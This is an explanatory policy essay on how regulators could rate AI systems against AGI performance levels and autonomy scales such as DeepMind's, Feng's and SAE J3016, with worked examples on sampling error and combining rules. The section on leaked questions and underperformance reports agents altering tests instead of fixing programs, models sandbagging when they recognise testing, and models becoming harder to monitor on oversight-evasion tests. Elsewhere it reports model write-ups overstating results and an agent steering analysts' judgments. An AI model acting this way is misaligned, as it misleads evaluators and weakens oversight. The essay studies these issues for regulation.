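Chojecki tries to remove the vagueness by giving each level a set of minimum scores. His scale for autonomous AI takes its inspiration from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. It runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, "full AGI", with AAI-5 for superintelligence. Testers measure a system on ten axes, each scored from 0 to 1, and give it the highest level at which it passes every requirement. These are five of the axes:

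| Axis | AAI-2, self-improving AI | AAI-3, "baby AGI" | AAI-4, full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The system must also keep working as conditions change. To reach AAI-2, it must keep at least 80% of its original score for seven days while testers alter the software around it and nobody repairs it. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool by itself, and the resulting improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool. An inspector could check these requirements from logs. For a regulator, these requirements are the best part of the scheme because they test what a system does over time, but they also lengthen the review.

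The thresholds look more exact than they are. Testers convert each raw result into a score by placing it between a lower and an upper reference point:

score = (result − lower point) / (upper point − lower point)

If a system performs adequately in 60% of task families and the reference points are 40% and 80%, its generality score is 0.50, just enough for AAI-3. If the testers move the upper point to 90%, the score falls to 0.40 and the system no longer qualifies. Chojecki requires testers to publish the reference points and keep them fixed for a period, but someone still has to choose them. His experiments are synthetic, so they don't provide a tested rating of a real product.

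The scale may also surprise a legislator because every level from AAI-2 upwards requires a system to improve itself. A model that never changed after release would stay at AAI-1 even if it outperformed every expert. The definitions have also changed. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), dated sixteen days after the first paper, uses AAI-2 for broadly capable assistants and introduces sustained self-improvement only at AAI-4. A statute that referred only to "AAI-2" could mean either definition, so the drafter would have to copy the requirements into the text or cite a dated version.

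### How the definitions compare

Aguilera Briones compared these approaches by asking how well each could settle a public dispute about whether AGI had arrived. The method sorts definitions into families by what they count, takes one example from each, and gives it a high, partial or low mark on five criteria:

| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Stated role of autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stability over time |
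|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacement of human labour (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a scale (DeepMind's levels) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

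Aguilera Briones does not add the marks together, because a total would hide the differences. A separate audit covers who wrote each definition and who may change it.

The comparison explains why the earlier strong claim, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, held only under a performance-based definition. People who make the claim borrow the demanding-sounding phrase "well-educated adult" but apply it to tasks they choose. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to the whole range of abilities, so a score of zero on any one ability refutes the claim.

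This diagnosis is useful, but the marks are one person's judgment, and Aguilera Briones says independent raters have not yet tested the method. Some marks are open to dispute. The Hendrycks definition gets a high mark for having a clear test, although its authors expect different graders to produce different scores. The evidence has also aged, because part of the case against the claim was that the best competition entry solved only 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

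The criteria also suit Aguilera Briones's purpose, which was to find definitions that could settle whether AGI had arrived. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to prompt early protective action could reasonably accept more false alarms, and deployment review is closer to that purpose. A cruder scale may be enough if a wrong rating leads only to a few weeks of unnecessary testing, but a ban needs a definition that can withstand a determined challenge.

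### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

Some researchers would rather stop measuring progress towards AGI. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term makes people who want different things appear to agree. They say it also hides value judgments about which abilities matter and lets researchers put off deciding what their systems are for. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals and give more of the people affected a say in choosing them.

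Graded scales answer part of this objection. They replace a single threshold with several levels, which Aguilera Briones thinks makes it harder to change the standard after a system meets it. They also make some of the value judgments explicit. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give speed the same weight as reasoning, and they invite readers to argue for a different weighting.

But testing cannot show that speed deserves a tenth of the score, because the right weight depends on what the score is for. On this point, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have the stronger case. A legislature that wants to review AI because it may displace accountants will learn little from a total that includes musical judgment, and would do better to test the systems on accountancy.

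## Rating a real system against the levels

To find out whether a system has reached the Expert level, an official must choose tasks, recruit people to compare it with, fix the test conditions, score the answers, convert the scores to percentiles and combine the percentiles into a level. Burnell and colleagues describe most of this procedure but stop at a profile of separate faculties, so anyone who needs a single level must work out how to combine the percentiles.

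In the invented profile below, testers have ranked one system against skilled adults in ten families of tasks. A percentile of 90 means that the system outperformed 90% of the people tested.

| Task family (invented example) | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 |
| Programming | 97 |
| Reading and summarising | 95 |
| Technical writing | 93 |
| Legal research | 92 |
| Financial analysis | 91 |
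| Medical diagnosis | 88 |
| Planning a project | 74 |
| Negotiation | 55 |
| Learning a new job over several weeks | 30 |

Depending on how the testers combine these figures, the system is Expert, Competent or Emerging.

### Choosing the tasks

The designers of a benchmark can raise or lower a system's level by deciding what to include. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations in fields chosen by their share of GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call that method a mistake. They expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields where an expensive model pays for itself. Their benchmark therefore covers eleven fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When they released it in November 2026, the best model scored 12%.

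That selection suits someone who wants to follow the strongest models. A legislature worried about clerical jobs would want to restore government and insurance, and might get a very different result.

The rating also depends on how testers group tasks into families. In the invented profile, the system is at or above the 90th percentile in six of ten families. If the testers split negotiation and learning into two families each and got the same results, the system would have six of twelve. Under a rule that required more than half, it would lose its Expert rating without having changed. A regulator should therefore settle the list of families before anyone tests a system.

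Burnell and colleagues want tasks in several formats, because the quirks of one format can distort a score. They would include tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, as well as tasks at the limits of human ability. They also insist that such tests can't replace trials on the work a system will do. A hospital buying a diagnostic assistant still has to try it on the hospital's own cases, whatever the assistant's percentile for reasoning.

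### Recruiting the people

Changing the comparison group can move a system by two levels. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that this figure relied on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 was thus Expert, Competent or Emerging on that exam, depending on the comparison group. The people who passed are the closest match to DeepMind's "skilled adults".

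The effect is stronger for rare skills. Suppose one adult in twenty can program. A system that outperformed only a tenth of programmers would outperform 95.5% of all adults, so it would rate as Expert compared with all adults but Emerging compared with programmers.

Testers also have to decide how to count people who give up. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Its human baseline is the median number of moves among players who finished a level, so it leaves out everyone who didn't. If 60 out of 100 players finish, the median finisher has done better than about 70 of the 100. Astra beat this baseline on nearly every level, which is a stronger result than beating the median of everyone who tried.

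Other weaknesses in a baseline can inflate the system's percentile. For example, tired volunteers, or experts working without their usual software, perform below their real ability.

### Fixing the set-up

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. ARC Prize's results for Astra show how much it can affect a score. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on the "low" setting for reasoning effort and 62.7% on the highest. With the harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting. A developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold could run an honest test on a low setting and report the result.

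Comparisons between models have the same problem. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's earlier coverage, gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still a very large increase.

Tools raise a similar problem. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human players had no comparable tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

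Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because separating a model from the software around it is becoming impractical. However, if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. This matters little for deployment review, since customers will have the search tool too. A reviewer should test the product as sold and then again with the strongest set-up available, because a customer may build better software around the model than the developer did.

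### From scores to percentiles

Once the people and the system have done the same tasks, the testers count the share of people whom the system outperformed. That share depends partly on who happened to be in the sample. For a true percentile *p*, written as a fraction, and *n* people, the usual measure of this error is:

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

If a system's true score is at the 90th percentile and it is compared with 50 testers, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. About 95% of such panels would place the system within two standard errors of its true percentile, or between about the 82nd and the 98th. One panel might therefore rate it Expert and another Competent.

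Suppose that the ten figures in the invented profile are the system's true percentiles, and that it is tested against a separate panel of 50 people in each family. Because of sampling error, the number of families in which it reaches the 90th percentile would fall short of a majority about 36% of the time. Reducing the margin of error to plus or minus two points would take roughly 860 people with the relevant skill for a single family.

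A panel of 50 people is too small to identify the 99th percentile, because each person counts for two percentage points and the highest possible results are 98 and 100. A system truly at the 95th percentile would beat all 50 people about 8% of the time. Level 5 is even harder to rate because it requires comparison with the best human performance, and Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

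A rating can also be wrong because the tasks are badly written, are too alike, or measure something other than the intended ability. Models are partly random too, so their results can vary wildly when they repeat a complex task. Testers can run each task several times, but they must then choose between the average, which is closer to what a user will get, and the best attempt, which is closer to what a determined user could obtain.

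### Combining the percentiles

Five reasonable rules give these results for the invented profile:

| Rule | Deciding figure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the families | Sixth highest, 91 | Expert |
| At least 80% of the families | Eighth highest, 74 | Competent |
| Every family | Lowest, 30 | Emerging |
| Mean percentile | 81.4 | Competent |
| Median percentile | 91.5 | Expert |

Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of the families a system must pass, so a drafter has to choose one, and each choice has a drawback. Under a majority rule, a system could be useless in four families and still count as Expert. If a system must pass in every family, a developer who wanted to avoid a review would have a reason to leave one weakness unfixed.

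The 80% rule tolerates some weakness without ignoring it. For this system, it is also more stable than the majority rule, which depends on a figure of 91, one point above the threshold of 90. The 80% rule depends on a figure of 74, which is far enough from both 50 and 90 that a new panel would rarely change the level.

A mean of percentiles is hard to interpret because percentiles are not equal steps of ability. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th takes a much larger improvement than moving from the 50th to the 59th. Testers could convert each percentile to its distance from the average on that curve, take the mean of those distances and convert it back to a percentile. They would get about the 87th percentile instead of the 81st. The level is the same either way here, but for a system closer to a boundary between levels, the averaging method would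 determine the level.

*Beyond the Turing test*, from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises an article that argues against rating systems on a single scale. The article proposes asking whether a system's mix of strengths and weaknesses suits a particular role. That profile is more useful than a level for deciding on deployment, but a legal trigger needs a yes-or-no answer. A law could use the level to decide whether to hold a review and the profile to decide what the reviewers examine.

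### Evidence on expert-level work

The published evidence covers parts of this procedure, with different tasks and standards of comparison. GDPval comes closest because it compares models with professionals. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their jobs along with their own solutions. Other professionals compare each solution with a model's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*, and by the autumn of 2025 the best model scored just under half.

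If the professionals are typical of their occupations, a model's win rate against them is roughly its percentile. But a level also depends on how performance varies between occupations, which an average doesn't show. A model that won 90% of comparisons in half the occupations and 10% in the rest would average 50%. OpenAI acknowledged that the test needed to cover more industries and more interactive work.

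OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran its own adaptation of the test. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Under the standard Elo formula, Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra averaged only 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early. Astra did better than Sol on a test of business workflows (69% to 60%) and on questions about professional documents (31% to 27%).

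On a newer version of the same adaptation, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The ranking compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether the leader is better than the median accountant.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. That figure is too old to rate a current system, but the all-or-nothing standard is useful because it exposes failures that a partial score would hide.

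METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete instead of by percentile. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best model of March 2025, this was about an hour. Today's strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The measure is good for tracking progress, but succeeding on half of all day-long jobs is different from performing at the 50th percentile, because most competent programmers would finish most of those jobs given a day.

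Humanity's Last Exam measures knowledge and reasoning with very hard questions written by specialists in many disciplines. In Phan and colleagues' paper of January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. On HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. None of these figures is a percentile. A chemist would fail most of the exam but might still beat the model on the chemistry questions, so testers would have to compare people and models one subject at a time.

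Models have done less well in recent trials on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. That is one demanding employer's standard, but employers make the same kind of judgment when they decide whether to replace someone with AI.

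Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

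Mathematics is at the high end of the profile. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao examined that result in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

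No human mathematician had settled those problems, so AI's best work belongs at the top of any percentile scale for mathematics. Calculating a percentile for the whole family would also require counting the failed attempts, which people rarely publish.

Strength can vary even within one field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering. When profiles are this uneven, the rating depends heavily on the list of tasks and the rule for combining them. A current system might well reach Expert under a majority rule if the list favoured mathematics, exams and short coding problems. If the rule were 80% and the list gave proper weight to long projects and ordinary office work, the published evidence would not establish that the system reaches even Competent.

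### Leaked questions and deliberate underperformance

A high score is weaker evidence if the model saw the questions during training. OpenAI worried about this with Astra, which scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Keeping questions secret also helps but may not be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered an area, which creates new forms of contamination. For example, a developer can train a model on thousands of puzzles that resemble the secret ones without seeing a real question.

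Agents can also take shortcuts. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, review work showing that agents often exploit such shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise them. One remedy they describe is to analyse the agents' logs automatically, so that testers can see how an agent reached its answer. Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results.

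All of these faults make a system look more capable than it is, but others make it look less capable. Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested, and a model that does so may behave differently in use. It may also underperform on the test, because its developer trained it to or because its reasoning links a high score with unwelcome restrictions. Testers can look for this in the model's written reasoning, but that evidence is becoming less dependable. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

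For a legal trigger, underperformance is the more dangerous fault because it lets a system avoid review altogether. Testers can't prove that a model has performed as well as it can, but they can train it briefly on a few examples of the task. If its score then rises sharply, it probably had the ability already.

### Checking the claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman's claim in September 2026 was the most prominent of the year, but not the first. In February, four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson's article for the university describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem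 solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The academics judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers.

Neither claim gets far through the procedure:

| Step | Brockman on Astra | The *Nature* comment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Using a computer, with benchmark results in support | Conversation, olympiads, PhD-level problems, practical reasoning |
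| People | Unspecified | Individual humans in general |
| Set-up | ARC Prize's harness that preserves hidden reasoning, for the headline game score | Unspecified |
| Percentiles | None for most tasks | None |
| Rule for combining | None | None |

Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler records, but he did not offer a rating. He emphasized Astra's control of a computer, which he said often worked through forms and web pages at superhuman speed, according to Information Age. Speed makes a system more useful, but DeepMind's levels rank how well it does a task, and a fast system can still make mistakes.

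TNW quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That is also a fair verdict on whether Astra had reached Competent. The evidence did not rule it out, but nobody had published the comparisons with skilled adults that would establish it. Finding trivial things Astra can't do, as Walsh predicted people would, would not settle the matter either, because a few odd failures would make no difference under a majority rule but could be decisive if every family had to pass.

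The *Nature* comment gives no percentiles, but its argument is better than that omission suggests because it uses a different standard. Chen and his co-authors say it is unfair to demand that a machine do every cognitive task, since no individual can. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. DeepMind's Level 2, Competent AGI, by contrast, compares a system with median lawyers on law, median programmers on code and median translators on translation. Hardly any person could match all of them, so a model could be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person and still fall short of Level 2.

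Critics found the comment less careful with its own terms. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the comment begins with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later treats it as bias to require those that involve a body.

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by output, using the old argument that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. DeepMind's scale deliberately ignores how a system produces its answers, so this objection does not refute a rating in principle. It matters in practice when test questions leak, because a model that has stored the answers may fail on questions it hasn't seen.

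An official rating Astra in September would have had strong evidence in mathematics, a result above the median ordinary player's in unfamiliar games, and no comparison with professionals in most occupations. If the law required a majority or 80% of families to pass, the official would have had to commission the missing tests, with hundreds of skilled people in each family. If it required every family to pass, one well-documented result below the median would have kept Astra at Emerging.

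## Grading autonomy separately from performance

A customer who gives a chatbot access to a bank account raises its autonomy without changing its performance, so the two need separate scales.

Engineers graded machine autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment.

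### DeepMind's six autonomy levels

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy by how a person and an AI system divide the work. They also forecast which performance level "unlocks" each arrangement, meaning the level at which people could successfully deploy and adopt it.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Performance that would probably unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper | None |
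| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and hands over dull parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
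| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A self-directing personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

General systems tend to make a given level of autonomy possible at lower performance than narrow systems do, because their abilities are uneven and people can give them more independence on the tasks they do best.

Unlocking a level of autonomy does not oblige anyone to use it. Morris and colleagues expect that even after fully self-driving cars are common, people will still want cars without automation for teaching learners, holding driving tests, driving for pleasure, and travelling in weather that obscures the sensors.

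People can also grant autonomy earlier than the forecast suggests. Companies now leave agents running unattended, although DeepMind's researchers have not rated any model as even Competent AGI. An official who inferred a model's autonomy from its performance level would wrongly conclude that nobody was using unattended agents.

Both scales have a level called "Expert." On the performance scale it is Level 3, while on the autonomy scale it is Level 4 and means that the AI leads the work. A bill that regulated "expert-level AI" could refer to either, even if it added "as defined by DeepMind."

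Morris and colleagues say their definition of Autonomy Level 5 implies that the AI acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. A developer could therefore argue that a reckless agent was not at Level 5 because it failed to ask for help when it should have. A legal trigger should define Level 5 by whether anyone supervises the agent, regardless of how well it behaves.

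### Grading by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid that problem by defining autonomy as how far the developer designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with one agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request, to explain the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

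| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and expertise |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, help when it is stuck, or consent to consequential actions |
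| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or shut it down |

Feng's scale reuses some of DeepMind's terms with different meanings. DeepMind's "consultant" is an AI that acts when a person consults it, whereas the consultant at L3 on Feng's scale is the person, and the agent runs the project. "Collaborator" is Level 3 on DeepMind's scale but L2 on Feng's. A law or contract that requires "Level 3 autonomy or below" therefore has to specify which scale it uses.

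Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through thousands of sums unsupervised. Another agent might browse the web, run code and edit files, yet stop for advice before each step. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat the calculator agent as the greater concern.

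Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a chatbot becomes an agent through a change in structure, when a developer puts the model in a loop that turns its output into an action, feeds back the result, and repeats. They reject the idea of an autonomy scale, although many of the eleven legal and policy frameworks they surveyed treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that even the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older, smaller model in such a loop, with permission to change a database, has a great deal.

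Laws aimed at "the most advanced" models can miss how autonomously a system acts. A structural test, which checks whether a system runs in a loop and what permissions it has, is easier for an inspector to apply than a measure of independence. But it is too coarse to replace levels of autonomy. Two agents may have the same loop and the same access to a bank account, and it still matters whether one of them has to wait for a person to approve each payment.

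### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body (a government agency, non-profit or company) certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The certifier would then run private tests. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer would have to renew it after changing any of these, perhaps through a faster procedure for minor changes.

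Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, testers grade it L5. Otherwise, they repeat the test with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help it needs determines its level.

This procedure partly undoes the distinction between autonomy and performance. An agent that pauses for approval will stall in the first round, so the test does detect that design choice. But an agent that runs unsupervised and makes many mistakes will also fail the first round, and it may get a lower autonomy grade because it is incompetent. A regulator would most want to know about that agent. It would be safer to grade autonomy from the product's permissions and approval steps, and to report the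 success rate separately.

Published documents rarely supply enough evidence to grade either autonomy or performance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, all at L2 or above. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model. The index relied on documents and developers' replies and did not test the agents, so some developers may have unpublished evaluations, which a certifier would need the power to demand.

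### How much autonomy people grant

The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, because the company can follow whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Feng's scale has no obvious place for a user who approves nothing in advance but can redirect the agent at any moment.

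The same study supports grading autonomy separately. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest uninterrupted turns (the top one in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without the jumps at each release that would be expected if better models were the only cause. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

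Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see the rest of its customers' systems, where someone might have reviewed the work later.

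In August 2026 Anthropic gave many users' agents more autonomy by changing a setting. Claude Code had asked for permission before each action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans would instead use an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

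Anthropic argued that human approval had become a formality. Users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught about 5%.

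Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own projects. Still, the experiment supports Feng and colleagues' concern that a disengaged user at L4 will approve anything. A company could truthfully tell a regulator that a person signs off on every action, although that person might catch few of the harmful ones.

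People defer on matters of judgment as well. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure: people make about 70% of decisions about what to do, though they leave most decisions about how to do it to the agent. But a count of the decisions people formally make does not show how many of them the agent steered.

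Autonomy can also fall while models improve. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on monthly surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% let agents make some changes to live software without human review or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Two monthly surveys are weak evidence of a trend, but nothing about the models would explain a drop. Shoppers are even more cautious. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) reports that one in ten already trust an agent to complete a purchase without their approval, and *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a majority are not ready for this.

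### One model as a drafting aid and a purchasing agent

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses one model in two ways. In the office, a manager asks it to draft an order for gloves and anaesthetic, reads the draft, and emails it to the supplier. In the warehouse, the model checks the stock database every night, chooses suppliers, and pays them from the company's account. Nobody looks at those orders until the end of the month.

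| | Drafting aid | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance level (invented) | Competent | Competent |
| DeepMind autonomy level | 2: Consultant | 5: Agent |
| Feng's level | L1: user as operator | L5: user as observer |
| What the model can change | The text of a draft | Orders and the bank balance |
| Who can stop a wrong order | The manager, before sending it | Nobody, before payment |

If each use produces 400 orders a month and the model gets the quantity wrong in one order out of 200, it makes two mistakes a month in each role. If the manager catches nine mistakes out of ten, the drafting aid causes one wrong order every five months, while the purchasing agent causes two every month. If the manager were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the drafting aid would cause about 1.7 wrong orders a month, almost as many as the agent.

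A legal trigger set at Expert performance would cover neither product, because the model is only Competent. If the legislature lowered the trigger to Competent, the drafting aid and every other writing tool based on the model would need the same review as the agent.

A trigger set at Autonomy Level 5 would separate the two products, but it would also catch a weak system that only reordered gloves when stock ran low. It would miss a much stronger model that only gave advice, even if the advice could help a customer commit a serious crime, because a person would carry out each step. Some proposals combine autonomy with other properties in one tier, but a rule that required both Expert performance and high autonomy would again miss the purchasing agent.

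Suppose instead that the agent passed its review in March, when it could only propose orders and the manager approved each payment. That put it at L4. In May the clinics turn on automatic approval for anything under £500. In July a software update adds a tool for opening credit accounts with suppliers. The agent can now commit the company to debts nobody has approved, even though it still uses the model the reviewers tested.

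Under Feng's scheme, the certificate would have lapsed in May, but someone has to notice the change and report it. The model's developer may not know about it, since Anthropic says it has limited visibility into how its customers build their agents. Osmond and Jego make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which assigns duties to a "provider" who develops a system and a "deployer" who uses it. They argue that a deployer who connects someone else's model to a live database has changed what the system is, and that the Act gives no clear way to divide responsibility for the result. A review that is meant to last needs to list the changes that reopen it, such as new payment powers or the removal of an approval step, and require whoever makes such a change to report it.

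### A scale that became law: the levels of driving automation

The best precedent for putting levels into law is J3016, a document in which SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. From early on, SAE International's *Automated driving* presented the standard as useful to lawyers as well as engineers. The ARC framework cites J3016 as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation, and Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on it.

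The levels in SAE International's *J3016* (2016) describe how a driving feature and a person share the work:

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the feature asks |
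| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and reaches a safe state by itself | Need not respond |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a person could drive | Need not respond |

SAE International's levels of driving automation measure a car's autonomy, not how well it drives. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace may be much less capable than a Level 2 car on a motorway. Levels 1 to 4 also depend on the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, so SAE International says that an accurate description of a feature below Level 5 must state those conditions as well as the level.

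A level applies to a single feature, not to a whole car. One car might have cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4. Similarly, the autonomy of the dental clinics' model depends on the product it is used in.

#### Levels that manufacturers assign

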